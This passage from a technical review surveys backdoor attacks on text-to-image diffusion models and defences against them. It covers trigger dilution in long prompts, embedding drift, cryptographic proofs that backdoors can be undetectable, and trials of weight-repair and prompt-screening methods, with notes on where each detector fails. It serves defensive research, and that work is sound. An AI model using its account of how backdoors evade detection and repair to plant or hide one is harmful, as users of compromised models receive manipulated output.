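Each row corresponds to one location in the image and each column to one of the M tokens in the prompt. Q and K contain the queries and keys, each of length d. The softmax function makes every row add up to 1, so the tokens share a fixed amount of attention. If they share it equally, each gets 1/M, and lengthening a prompt from 6 tokens to 24 would cut the share of a one-token trigger from 1/6 to 1/24.

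The same calculation applies to the words the user cares about. If "cat" is one of the original 6 tokens, its share also falls from 1/6 to 1/24. The argument therefore doesn't explain why dilution would weaken the trigger more than the rest of the request, unless a backdoor needs more attention to work than an ordinary word does. The added details compete with the user's own words, so dilution by itself implies some loss of fidelity.

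Equal attention is a strong assumption. Softmax turns differences between scores into ratios, so a token with a much higher score than the others can keep most of the attention in a long prompt. If the trigger's score is higher than every other token's by a, and the others are equal, its share is:

eᵃ / (eᵃ + M − 1)

With a = 0, this gives 1/M again. With a = 5, the trigger gets about 97% of the attention in a 6-token prompt and 87% in a 24-token prompt, so quadrupling the prompt length hardly weakens the trigger.

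Some attacks seem to work this way. In 2024, Chew and colleagues observed that the trigger takes over the cross-attention in VillanDiffusion and Rickrolling but not in Textual Inversion, and their PEPPER paper adds EvilEdit as another exception. If long prompts weaken backdoors through dilution, they should weaken Textual Inversion and EvilEdit most. The table compares the PEPPER paper's ASR results for undefended models on short and long prompts, as judged by CLIP.

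| Attack | Trigger takes over attention | ASR, short prompts | ASR, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvilEdit | No | 100% | 0–2% |
| Textual Inversion | No | 100% | 21–30% |
| Rickrolling | Yes | 100% | 50–67% |
| VillanDiffusion | Yes | 56–100% | 43–100% |

The order matches the argument's prediction. The success rate of VillanDiffusion's "latte coffee" trigger even rose, from 97% to 100%. But the pattern is rough, since GPT-4o judged that both Textual Inversion triggers succeeded on 42% of long prompts, about the same as two of the three VillanDiffusion triggers.

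The long prompts may also explain part of the drop. Chew and colleagues added the trigger to everyday captions, placing it at the end in the examples they print, as in "Man in a park taking a picture with his phone. beautiful car". Even a clean model might leave out a car unrelated to the rest of the scene. The near-zero ASR for EvilEdit may therefore be weak evidence of how the attack performs when a user writes a long, detailed prompt about a beautiful cat.

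### Damage from the attack itself

The utility term covers only the benign prompts that the attacker includes in training, and output for some others may get worse. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (Chen and Zhu, February 2026) studied this in the Rickrolling model whose target was a black-and-white style. Even without a trigger, the prompt "a black and white photo of a cat" could produce a colour picture.

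Chen and Zhu attribute this to competition between the two parts of the attack objective. One part pulls triggered prompts towards the target's embedding, and the other is meant to keep benign embeddings in place. They argue that the target itself moves little, but the space around it has to stretch to fit the triggered prompts. Small differences in wording near the target then cause unusually large changes in the embedding. The damaged prompts are those close in meaning to the attacker's target, whereas the neighbourhood effect in the PEPPER paper concerns phrases close to the trigger.

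To measure the drift, Chen and Zhu combined 20 subjects, such as a horse or a bridge, with 6 descriptions of the target style, such as "grayscale photo". They compared these 120 prompts with 120 controls that used neutral descriptions. The drift score for a prompt is 1 minus the cosine similarity between its embeddings in the clean and backdoored encoders, so 0 means the two point in the same direction. Average drift was 9.4 times as high for black-and-white prompts as for the controls. The ratio was 3.2 for an attack whose target was a blurry style and 1.5 for one whose target was a dog.

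The generated images also got worse, which does not always happen when embeddings shift. CLIP similarity fell significantly more on black-and-white prompts than on the controls (p < 0.001), and the fall reached 0.10, or about a third. The difference was not significant for the Rickrolling attack with a dog as its target (p = 0.83).

Chen and Zhu nevertheless describe the dog attack as causing severe failures on the worst-affected prompts, but their figures hardly support this. At the 5th percentile, dog-related prompts lost 0.026 and unrelated prompts lost 0.023. At the 1st percentile, the unrelated prompts did slightly worse. Nightshade, a different object attack, caused clear damage. When Chen and Zhu reproduced it by training a model on 100 mislabelled pet pictures, with cats as the target, CLIP similarity fell on trigger-free prompts about cats. Drift can therefore harm ordinary output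 after both object and style attacks, but how much depends on the attack. Chen and Zhu left attacks on the denoiser to future work.

Drift makes it harder to decide what a defence should preserve. Suppose the clean model scores 0.30 on black-and-white prompts, the backdoored model 0.28 and the repaired model 0.28. The repair did no harm compared with the no-defence baseline, but users still get output that scores 0.02 lower than the clean model's. Chen and Zhu argue that erasing a trigger will typically have this result, because the edit changes how the model represents the trigger but leaves its output on trigger-free prompts as it was after the attack. They did not measure models after such edits.

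If a defence restored the black-and-white pictures, its outputs would differ from the backdoored model's, and a measure of that difference would count the improvement as damage. Comparison with the backdoored model is suited to measuring the harm done by the defence itself, and comparison with the clean model to measuring what users have lost overall. Researchers who have a clean model should report both.

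Chen and Zhu suggest repairing drift by aligning the damaged encoder with a clean one on a wide range of prompts. For an attack like Rickrolling, which fine-tunes the CLIP text encoder in Stable Diffusion, a defender with a trusted copy of the original encoder could presumably restore that copy instead. Replacing the encoder would be harder if the model's owner had also made legitimate changes to it that users rely on.

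### What theorists have proved

Experiments can show that particular defences fail or cause damage, but not whether a better defence is possible. Theorists have studied that question mainly for predictors, which give each input a label or a number.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan-approval model. The firm plants a backdoor that lets it turn any rejection into an approval by slightly changing the application, for example the last digits of the loan amount. The paper proves that in some cases the bank cannot detect the backdoor.

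The first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature check that runs alongside the original model. If part of the input is a valid signature of the rest, the check changes the model's answer. Without the key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ. The proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist.

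A defender who can read the weights might notice the added check. The second construction hides the backdoor from this defender too, but the proof covers only certain simple networks with one hidden layer and random features. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Distinguishing the backdoored model from a clean one would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are hard, including one about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions).

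Fine-tuning is not guaranteed to remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any neural network into a modestly larger one that computes the same function but has zero gradient for every loss function. Gradient descent then leaves the weights unchanged, so the backdoor remains, although a defender would probably find it suspicious that training had no effect.

The 2022 paper also analyses a defence that does not depend on detection. It averages the model's answers over random variations of the input, within a radius σ. If the trigger changes the input by much less than σ, the averaging cancels its effect. But the bound on the added error grows with σ, and an attacker who knows σ can design a trigger that needs a larger change. In the extreme case, the noise needed to stop the backdoor could make the classifier useless on clean inputs. This result is a formal counterpart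 of the trade-off seen in image generators, though it does not show that every defence must give up quality for security.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that an attacker can also defeat this averaging by corrupting the answers for every input near a chosen one, so that all the variations give the same wrong answer. A prompt rewriter that tries only close paraphrases of "beautiful cat" could fail for the same reason.

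Their own method sends the model random inputs from the whole range and works out the wanted answer from the results. They illustrate this with a faulty program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating the process with new values of u and taking the most common answer therefore almost always gives the right result, even if the user doesn't know which inputs the program gets wrong.

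When the true answers are close to a linear function of n input variables, the method picks two random points on a straight line with the input of interest. It reads the model's answers at both points, extends the line to the input, and takes the median over many repetitions. This removes any backdoor, including an undetectable one, and needs only black-box access. But it reduces accuracy, because extending the line magnifies small errors at the two points. With 100 input variables, the basic version guarantees an answer within 1 unit only if the suspect model is accurate to within 1/2,000 of a unit on most inputs. For polynomials of degree d, the error can grow by a factor of order (nd²)ᵈ, which is 729,000 for 10 variables and degree 3, ignoring constants.

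The guarantees require the true answers to be close to a linear function, a polynomial or one of a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees, and the inputs to be spread uniformly over their range. The suspect model must also be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a few samples. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some structure of this kind in the true answers is necessary, because without it, querying the suspect model is no more useful than collecting fresh data and training a new one.

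These proofs do not settle the case of image generators. The impossibility result probably carries over in part, since a signature check could trigger a different picture as easily as a different label, though the 2022 paper does not prove this. The removal method is much harder to transfer. It needs a known rule that connects the right answer for one input to the right answers for others, and nobody has such a rule for deriving a picture of a dog from pictures of random other things. The method also combines many answers by a median or a majority vote, but a prompt for a dog has many different good answers, and averaging two good dog pictures produces a blur.

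Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, study adversarial inputs, which exploit a model's ordinary mistakes, rather than planted backdoors. They prove that every learnable classification task has either a defence that withstands all attackers with far less computing power than the defender (roughly the square root) or a single attack that beats all defenders with far less than the attacker. This can fail for tasks with many valid answers, and they construct one that has neither such a defence nor such an attack when the gap in computing power is slightly smaller.

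On the same kind of task, a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input can succeed where no fixed model of limited size can. The task is artificial and built from cryptographic tools, so the result shows only that such an advantage can exist. It does not show that, in image generators, defences that act on each prompt have this advantage over defences that repair the weights once.

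## Trials of repairing the model's weights

To repair a backdoored model, a defender needs a way to activate the backdoor and a source of the output the model should have produced instead. An unconditional model can itself supply both. Text-to-image models are harder to repair, especially when the trigger is part of what the user wants to see.

### Reconstructing a trigger from noise

*Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023) presented the first method for finding and removing backdoors in unconditional diffusion models, where the trigger is a pattern added to the starting noise. The defender has the model's weights but does not know the trigger or the target.

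The method begins by reconstructing the trigger. Adding a pattern to the starting noise shifts the noise's average, and the attacks known at the time trained the model to pass on a scaled version of that shift at every denoising step. The defender searches for a pattern τ that the model treats in this way, by minimising:

‖E[M(ε + τ, T)] − λτ‖

Here M is the model's noise prediction at the first denoising step, T, and E is the average over many samples of random noise ε. The number λ sets how much of the shift should remain. An and colleagues used 0.5 for standard diffusion models. The defender then adds the recovered pattern to fresh noise and generates a batch of pictures. If the pictures are nearly identical, the model probably has a backdoor.

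To remove the backdoor, the defender retrains the model alongside a frozen copy. One loss penalises the model when its prediction from triggered noise differs from the copy's prediction from the same noise without the trigger. Another keeps the model's predictions from trigger-free noise close to the copy's. The copy still contains the backdoor, but it behaves normally because it only receives trigger-free noise.

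With these two losses, about 20 updates disabled the attacker's trigger. But a new search could find a different pattern that still produced the target, and many more updates risked damaging ordinary output. An and colleagues therefore added the usual diffusion training loss on clean pictures. Using 10% of the original training data worked about as well as using the same number of pictures generated by the backdoored model. However, fine-tuning a BadDiffusion model on clean pictures alone left its ASR close to 100%.

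An and colleagues tested the full method on hundreds of models. On average, ASR fell by 99% and FID rose by 3%. The average rise in FID is this small because one of the seven groups of models, a set of latent diffusion models attacked with VillanDiffusion, improved by 31%. The other six got worse by 8.5% on average, and two of them by 17%. An and colleagues suggest that some models are more sensitive to training on small datasets.

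### Pruning, and disputes over the early results

*Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) searches for the trigger by finding a noise pattern that makes the model's outputs as similar to one another as possible, as measured by a ready-made image encoder. Even clean models produce only flat colour or static from some patterns, so the search also penalises pictures with extremely low or high entropy, a measure of how varied the pixels are. Without this penalty, detection accuracy fell from 97–100% to 51–75%, depending on the attack.

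Once they have a trigger, Jiang and colleagues prune the channels that respond to it. A channel is a group of weights that jointly compute one feature in a layer. For each channel, they multiply every weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight and add up the absolute values to estimate how much the loss would change without the channel. They calculate this sum separately for ordinary and triggered inputs, and prune the channels where the two sums differ most. They then fine-tune the pruned model on clean pictures while keeping its predictions close to those of the unpruned model.

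Targeted pruning removed the backdoors by deleting only 1–2% of the channels. Diff-Pruning, an older method that deletes the channels least useful for ordinary pictures, had to delete 7–13%. Because the targeted method used rough knowledge of what the trigger looks like, it could delete fewer channels and lost about half as much quality. FID rose by 2.8 to 4.1, compared with 4.4 to 8.5 for Diff-Pruning.

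These figures are not comparable with Elijah's. An and colleagues report relative changes, so their 0.03 means 3%. Jiang and colleagues are presumably reporting FID points, since a relative change of 3.5 would mean that FID more than quadrupled. They also compared the two methods only on reconstructing triggers, not on removing backdoors.

In that comparison, Elijah performed poorly against VillanDiffusion. Elijah's reconstructed triggers produced the target at most 12% of the time, against 83–100% for those from Diff-Cleanse. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (Truong and Le, 2025) attributes Elijah's weakness to its use of only the first denoising step, which leaves out information from later steps. The paper found that Elijah also performed poorly on complex triggers and on models trained on few poisoned examples.

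A defence can repair a model well even if it reconstructs the trigger poorly. Jiang and colleagues found that their pruning still worked when the reconstructed trigger only weakly activated the backdoor. Elijah's reported ASR reductions of 96–100% on VillanDiffusion backdoors could therefore be correct even if its triggers were inaccurate.

Yang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework Based on Distribution Shift Modeling*, reconstruct the trigger from three denoising steps instead of one. This lowered the squared error between the reconstructed and real triggers from 0.156 to 0.018. Their repair is otherwise very similar to Elijah's, with a frozen copy and the same kinds of loss. They report a final ASR of 2% and an FID of 3.12, compared with 13% and 3.18 for Elijah. If these results are reliable, the better reconstruction improved security and barely changed quality.

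One of Yang and colleagues' weaker criticisms of Elijah is that it needs real data to preserve quality, since An and colleagues had shown that generated pictures work as well. The two groups also got different results from simple fine-tuning, which reduced ASR to 28% in the 2026 paper but barely changed it in the 2023 one. Differences in the models or the training could explain this, but neither paper establishes the cause. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires access to the weights and has limited success with text triggers.

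### Locating a text trigger and erasing its meaning

*T2IShield* looks for a text trigger within a prompt that its detector has flagged, because such a trigger leaves the starting noise unchanged and a search for a noise pattern would not find it. It generates a picture from the first half of the prompt and compares it with the picture from the whole prompt, using an image encoder such as CLIP. If the two are similar enough, the search continues in that half. Otherwise it tries the second half, and if that picture is not similar enough either, it treats the prompt as a false alarm. Finding a one-token trigger in an eight-token prompt takes three rounds and at most six extra pictures.

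The defender then edits the model so that it represents the located trigger like an empty prompt. According to the paper, the search had an F1 score of 86.4%, which combines the share of triggers it found with the share of its detections that were correct. When the search had found the trigger, editing disabled 99% of the poisoned samples, so the full procedure must stop less than 99% of all attacks.

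The tests used Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, which suit this kind of search because they can replace the whole picture. The search would have more trouble with an attack that adds a small patch. Half a prompt usually produces a different scene from the full prompt, so the two pictures might look dissimilar even if both contained the patch. The search could also miss a trigger phrase such as "beautiful dog" by splitting it.

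Defenders can edit the weights with existing tools for changing concepts in image generators. UCE (Unified Concept Editing) alters the cross-attention weights in the denoiser, while ReFACT alters the text encoder. Wang and colleagues compared both with their own repair method, TNC-Detox, on Stable Diffusion v1.4. Each cell in the table gives the benign FID, measured against a clean reference model, followed by the ASR.

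| Attack and trigger | No defence | ReFACT | UCE | TNC-Detox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, an invisible character | 39.27 / 100% | 39.39 / 0.5% | 128.50 / 0.8% | 43.52 / 0% |
| BadT2I, "I like this photo." | 41.19 / 100% | 41.18 / 74.5% | 46.67 / 0.1% | 46.62 / 0% |
| EvilEdit, "beautiful dog" | 36.28 / 46.8% | 36.76 / 37.3% | 112.40 / 0.6% | 44.36 / 4% |
| DreamBooth, a special term for a dog toy | 54.80 / 92.9% | 54.75 / 81.7% | 73.27 / 91.4% | 35.11 / 2% |
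| Average | 42.89 / 84.9% | 43.02 / 48.5% | 90.21 / 23.2% | 42.40 / 1.5% |

On average, ReFACT left benign output almost unchanged but let about half of the attacks through, while UCE stopped more attacks but more than doubled the benign FID. Results varied widely between attacks. When the trigger was a single invisible character, UCE raised the benign FID from 39.27 to 128.50, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the character having no clear meaning, making it difficult for UCE to edit precisely. ReFACT removed the same backdoor with almost no loss of output quality. When the trigger was the sentence "I like this photo.", UCE worked well and ReFACT mostly failed.

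A defender who had located the trigger could try both tools and keep the better result. Against the two BadT2I attacks, this would have worked about as well as TNC-Detox. It would have worked better when the trigger was the invisible character, where ReFACT let 0.5% of attacks succeed but kept the benign FID 4 points lower than TNC-Detox did. Neither tool gave an acceptable result against DreamBooth, or against EvilEdit, where erasing the trigger also erases the dog.

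### Learning from the model's own clean output

A defender can also teach the model to ignore the trigger, rather than give the trigger an empty meaning. *Sealing The Backdoor* (Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and colleagues, 2025) does this with distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher and student are the same backdoored model, but the teacher receives a clean prompt, such as "Golden retriever puppy", and the student receives the same prompt with the trigger added. As in Elijah, the model's normal behaviour is the training target, so the defender needs neither a clean model nor the original training data.

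The method, called SKD-CAG, trains the student to reduce this loss:

L = (1 − α) · L_pred + α · L_attn

L_pred is the squared difference between the two noise predictions, and L_attn is the squared difference between the cross-attention maps. The weight α was 0.5 in the main tests. With α at 1, which leaves only L_attn, the method removed none of the backdoors.

The trigger has no attention map in the teacher's prompt, so Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues needed a substitute. They tried random noise, which scatters the trigger's influence over the picture; a black image, which removes that influence; and the map of a random word. They tested these versions on two BadT2I backdoors, one that adds a patch and one that makes pictures black and white. People judged whether the effect was gone from pictures for 100 prompts. The researchers measured quality with CLIP-IQA, a CLIP-based score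 that is higher for better-looking pictures.

| Repair | Patch removed | CLIP-IQA | Style removed | CLIP-IQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.650 | – | 0.702 |
| Concept erasure | 20% | 0.584 | 59% | 0.714 |
| Distillation without attention maps | 97% | 0.693 | 90% | 0.705 |
| SKD-CAG, random noise | 100% | 0.689 | 85% | 0.714 |
| SKD-CAG, black image | 98% | 0.707 | 93% | 0.716 |
| SKD-CAG, random word | 45% | 0.668 | 76% | 0.712 |

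The paper's abstract gives removal rates of 100% for patches and 93% for styles, but these come from different versions of the method. A defender who did not know the type of attack would have to choose one version. The black image looks like the best choice because it did clearly better on the style and nearly as well on the patch. With only 100 prompts, the gap between 98% and 100% on the patch could easily be chance.

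The quality scores are weaker evidence. Both measures used the same test prompts, and measuring removal requires the trigger, so the scores probably describe triggered pictures rather than benign ones. If so, some of the improvement over the unrepaired model may come from the patch being gone. CLIP-IQA also doesn't measure whether a picture shows what the user requested. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues observe that distillation without attention maps changed the pictures far more than the random-noise version, yet its score on the patch backdoor was slightly higher.

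SKD-CAG requires the defender to know at least part of the trigger. When the full trigger was "New Trigger", training with only the word "New" removed the patch from 99% of pictures, and training with only "Trigger" removed it from 95%. Identifying part of the trigger may therefore be enough, at least for this attack.

The more serious limitation is that the method assumes the trigger adds nothing to the user's request. It works for "New Trigger" because the prompt means the same without it. If the trigger is "beautiful dog", the teacher's prompt no longer mentions a dog, and the student would learn to leave the dog out, as with UCE. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues did not test such an attack.

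### Restricting the repair to the affected steps

TNC-Detox avoids this problem by taking the right picture from a separate, clean model. The repair starts with a prompt that Wang and colleagues' detector has flagged, along with a list of the denoising steps at which the model's noise predictions looked abnormal. The defender does not need to know which words trigger the backdoor.

A language model, DeepSeek-R1, turns the flagged prompt into 100 longer ones. It may add objects or scenery before or after the original text but must leave that text unchanged, so that any trigger survives. The clean model and the backdoored model each generate a picture for every new prompt, which gives the defender 100 sets of a prompt, a clean picture and a poisoned picture.

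Training uses two losses. The clean loss teaches the model what the triggered prompt should produce:

L_clean = ‖ε̂(x_clean, t, c) − ε‖²

This is the ordinary diffusion training loss for the clean picture x_clean, where ε̂ is the model's estimate of the added noise ε at step t, given the triggered prompt c. The decoupling loss compares the model's estimates for the clean picture and the poisoned one:

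L_decouple = cos(ε̂(x_clean, t, c), ε̂(x_poison, t, c))

The cosine is 1 when the two estimates point in the same direction and falls as they diverge, so minimising it pushes them apart. If both pictures contain the same added noise, accurate estimates of it are identical. The clean loss keeps the estimate for the clean picture accurate, so the model has to get worse at denoising the poisoned one. It gradually loses the ability to produce the attacker's picture from that prompt.

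Training applies the total loss, L_clean + 0.1 · L_decouple, only at the affected steps, which were the first 20% of the denoising process for the BadT2I attacks and the first 60% for EvilEdit and DreamBooth. Wang and colleagues expect the decoupling loss to reduce quality somewhat, because it disrupts the attacker's route without providing a better one. They restrict it to the affected steps to limit this harm.

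The procedure takes 50 updates with two examples each, or about three minutes on one A100 graphics processor. Ten extra prompts were enough to bring ASR to zero, although quality kept improving up to about 200. Wang and colleagues also repeated the trigger up to five times in a prompt to see whether a stronger signal would reactivate the backdoor, but only about 0.1% of the pictures then showed the target.

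Averaged over the four attacks, TNC-Detox reduced ASR from 84.9% to 1.5% and benign FID from 42.89 to 42.40. The FID average is misleading because benign output quality worsened for three of the four attacks. Benign FID rose by 4.25 and 5.43 for the two BadT2I attacks and by 8.08 for EvilEdit, but fell by 19.69 for DreamBooth. Without DreamBooth, average benign FID rose from 38.91 to 44.83.

The DreamBooth score may have improved because TNC-Detox trained the model on pictures from Stable Diffusion v1.4, which is apparently also the clean reference for the FID. Moving the model's ordinary pictures closer to the reference model's lowers the FID almost by definition, and the DreamBooth attack had moved them further away than the other attacks had.

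The method's clearest advantage is that it better recovers what the user wanted. For EvilEdit, the FID between triggered pictures and the clean model's pictures fell from 134.46 to 60.09, whereas UCE had lowered it only slightly. For DreamBooth, it fell from 179.13 to 36.01. A user who asks for a beautiful dog should now usually get a dog instead of a zebra or an empty scene. It is less certain whether the repaired model still draws other dogs equally well, because the benign prompts for EvilEdit included no dogs.

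When Wang and colleagues left out the decoupling loss, average ASR fell only to 39.2%, which they take as evidence that the loss is essential. But the loss may just make the repair faster. In a comparison by Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues, training without a decoupling loss on triggered prompts paired with the original clean images removed 97% of patches and 81% of style effects. That training ran for 200 passes through the data, whereas Wang and colleagues allowed only 50 updates.

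All four attacks in the repair trial changed the denoiser. The trial did not include VillanDiffusion or Rickrolling, which changes only the text encoder. The repair also starts from a single flagged prompt, so it may do nothing about a second backdoor with a different trigger.

### The price of stopping the last attacks

Wang and colleagues also measured how the length of training affects the results. They used the BadT2I model with the trigger "I like this photo." and compared training on every denoising step with training on only the affected steps.

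| Steps trained | Updates | ASR | Benign FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 41.19 |
| All | 50 | 41.8% | 44.73 |
| All | 100 | 5.2% | 46.96 |
| All | 200 | 0.3% | 50.62 |
| Affected only | 50 | 0.0% | 46.62 |

With training on all steps, every reduction in ASR came with lower quality, and later reductions lowered quality more per point. The first 50 updates cut ASR by 58 percentage points and raised the benign FID by 3.54. Going from 100 to 200 updates raised the FID by a similar amount, 3.66, but cut ASR by only another 5 points.

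A defender could reasonably stop early if the target is harmless, such as a coloured patch. If the target is illegal or dangerous, even an ASR of 5% may be unacceptable, and continuing would be worth the extra loss of quality.

Training only on the affected steps gave a much better trade-off between ASR and output quality. It reduced the ASR to zero, while 100 updates on all steps gave about the same benign FID but left the ASR at 5.2%. Training on all steps took 200 updates to bring the ASR close to zero, and worsened benign FID by 9.43 points. Targeted training worsened it by 5.43 points, a little over 40% less.

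Another test varied the share of steps that the training covered. As the share grew, ASR and both kinds of FID got worse. ASR may have risen partly because the same amount of training was spread over more steps, leaving less for the ones that matter. The training-length test is more informative because it gave the untargeted version up to four times as many updates, and that version still did more harm. However, this test covers only one attack. Small differences in FID may also come from the small set of benign prompts, though this is less likely to explain the steady rise from 41.19 to 50.62.

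### Whether a defender with a clean model needs the repair

TNC-Detox needs a trusted clean model, which a defender could use in place of the backdoored one. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the backdoored models were altered versions of Stable Diffusion v1.4, and the clean model was Stable Diffusion v1.4 itself. Switching to it would have been the better choice, because it would have removed the backdoor completely without any damage from repair.

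Repair makes more sense when the backdoored model can do something the clean one can't. Suppose a furniture company downloads a compromised model and fine-tunes it on thousands of private product photographs. The original Stable Diffusion can draw sofas, but not the company's. A three-minute repair would be attractive, because fine-tuning a clean download requires the photographs and more computing time, and the company may no longer have the photographs if a contractor did the work.

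The company also would not need the clean model's weights, because TNC-Detox uses only images that model generates. A few hundred images from a paid online service might be enough for a one-off repair, even if the service were too expensive to use for every customer or forbade the company from reselling access. The company would have to trust that the service's model did not share the backdoor.

The experiments do not cover this situation. The clean model would generate generic sofas, and training on them could weaken what the company's model had learned. The benign FID would not reveal the problem, because it improves as the model becomes more similar to the clean one, so it might even improve if the repair erased the company's style. The large drop for DreamBooth shows how far a repair can pull a fine-tuned model back towards the original, which was useful when the fine-tuning was an attack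 but would be a loss to the company.

When the trigger is a meaningless word or character, SKD-CAG seems the safer choice for such a company, because the model learns from its own output and so should keep its style. When the trigger is a meaningful phrase such as "beautiful sofa", the repair would still need an outside source for the right picture. To test TNC-Detox fairly here, researchers would have to fine-tune a backdoored model on a distinctive collection, repair it, and compare its benign pictures from before and after the repair.

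## Trials of screening and refusing prompts

A detector does not change the requests it accepts, so its drawbacks are that it refuses some harmless requests, adds delay and uses extra computation. The false positive rate therefore matters as much as the share of attacks caught, but few developers publish it.

### Testing whether different prompts give similar pictures

UFID, a black-box filter by Guan and colleagues, relies on a trigger still producing its target when the rest of the prompt changes. The filter makes several copies of the user's prompt and adds a random phrase to each, such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer". The model then generates a picture from the original and each copy, usually about four in total. Using an image encoder such as CLIP, the filter computes the cosine similarity of every pair of pictures. The sum of these similarities, scaled for the number of pictures,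 is the "graph density". If the density exceeds a threshold, the filter refuses the request. Otherwise, the user gets the picture from the original prompt. For unconditional models, the filter adds faint random noise to the starting noise instead of adding a phrase to a prompt.

In its developers' own tests, UFID's average AUROC was 0.99 or higher on unconditional models and 0.89 on text-to-image models. The developers gave no false positive rate, but it can be estimated from precision and recall. On one of the two text-to-image datasets, UFID flagged an average of 84% of triggered prompts (recall), and an average of 85% of the prompts it flagged contained a trigger (precision). If the test had equal numbers of benign and triggered prompts, UFID wrongly refused about 15% of the benign ones.

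Guan and colleagues also prove that benign pictures stay more varied than triggered ones after such changes, provided they were more varied by a set margin to begin with. This condition holds when the target is one fixed image, but not when the trigger only turns a dog into a cat, because the added phrases still change everything else. One picture might show a cat in a kitchen and another a cat beside Iron Man. The same problem arises when the trigger only adds a patch or changes the style. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that UFID performs worse when the attacker's targets are as varied as ordinary pictures.

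Developers of rival detectors have confirmed this weakness in retests. In *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, Zhai, Li and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.96 and 1.00 for UFID on two VillanDiffusion backdoors, which produce a fixed image. On EvilEdit, which swaps one object for another, UFID's AUROC was 0.43, slightly worse than guessing.

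Changing UFID's threshold would not help much. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-grained Prompt Screening* that UFID caught only 3% of EvilEdit attacks, and their precision figure implies that it wrongly flagged about 3% of benign prompts. With the setting used in the BlackMirror paper by Li and colleagues, it caught 67% of attacks but wrongly flagged 38% of benign prompts.

### Comparing the picture with the request

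BlackMirror is also a black-box method, but it checks whether the picture shows what the user asked for. Suppose a backdoor turns "beautiful dog" into a zebra, and a user asks for a beautiful dog asleep on a sofa. A language model lists the objects in the prompt, here a dog and a sofa. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, lists the objects in the picture several times, and the detector keeps those in at least half of the lists. The sofa matches the prompt, but the zebra is unexpected and the dog is missing.

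A mismatch alone is weak evidence, because image generators often add or omit things. In a second stage, BlackMirror randomly removes matching objects, such as the sofa, from the prompt and generates five new pictures. The vision-language model then checks whether each picture contains a zebra, and the probability it gives to "yes" is the score. For the missing dog, the score is the probability of "no". BlackMirror flags the prompt if any suspicious object's average score exceeds 0.999. Adding this stage cut the average share of benign prompts wrongly flagged from 93% to 15%.

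Separate questions cover patches and styles. The style question offers only six choices, such as oil painting and pixel art, so a backdoor that made every picture look like stained glass might go undetected.

Across eight backdoors, BlackMirror caught 95% of triggered prompts, compared with 80% for UFID, and had less than a third as many false positives. UFID did better only on VillanDiffusion, where it had no false positives and BlackMirror wrongly flagged 28% of benign prompts. The paper's text puts BlackMirror's false-positive rate below 5% for object swaps, but its results table gives 14% for BadT2I and 10% for EvilEdit.

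Some harmless prompts would probably fail screening every time. For example, a model asked for a birthday cake may always add candles, even though the user didn't mention them. The candles would then be unexpected and stable, like the zebra. Rewording the request might not help this user, because the model tends to add candles however the request is worded.

### Reading signals inside the model

The other detectors need more access, but most of them need fewer extra pictures.

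T2IShield looks for cross-attention maps that are too similar across the words of a prompt. It calls this effect the "Assimilation Phenomenon", which occurs when a trigger takes over the whole image. One variant, FTT, applies a threshold to a measure of how much the maps differ, and the other, CDA, also analyses their covariance. Xu and colleagues show why object swaps escape both. In an EvilEdit picture of a zebra walking among people, the words about walking and people still affect the image as usual, so the maps look much like those of a benign prompt.

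Xu and colleagues' own detector, GrainPS, looks for a word that changes the meaning of an object word. It pairs every word in the prompt with every object word and compares each pair with the object word alone, such as "beautiful cat" with "cat". For each, it compares the keys and values that the cross-attention layers compute from the text. These are very similar in a clean model but differ sharply if "beautiful" is part of a trigger.

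Some harmless words also change an object a great deal. For example, a motorcycle store is quite unlike a store. GrainPS therefore corrects each score using BERT, a separate language model that doesn't share the backdoor. If the two phrases also differ according to BERT, GrainPS treats the pair as less suspicious. It flags a word when enough of the word's pairs score below a threshold, and counts neighbouring words double. GrainPS depends on object words, so it is less clear how well it would detect a trigger that only adds a patch, which Xu and colleagues did not test.

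NaviT2I, by Zhai and colleagues, measures how much each word in a prompt changes the network's activations. It replaces one word at a time with a blank token, skipping common words such as "the", and runs only the first denoising step. For each word, it divides the change in activations by the change in the text embedding, so that a word doesn't look suspicious just because it carries a lot of meaning. The prompt's score is the largest of these ratios divided by the average of the lower ones.

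Zhai and colleagues justify using only the first step with an experiment in which they switched between a triggered and a benign prompt partway through generation. The final image followed whichever prompt came first, even when that prompt was used for fewer than half of the steps.

TNC-Detect, the grey-box method by Wang and colleagues, needs only the noise predictions. At each step t, it calculates the mean squared difference between neighbouring predictions:

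TNCₜ = MSE(ε̂ₜ, ε̂ₜ₋₁)

The auditor first records this value for 500 clean prompts and calculates its mean μₜ and standard deviation σₜ at every step. The detector flags a new prompt if its value exceeds μₜ + kₜσₜ at any checked step. The multiplier kₜ ranges from 2.5 at steps where benign values vary most to 6 at steps where they vary least.

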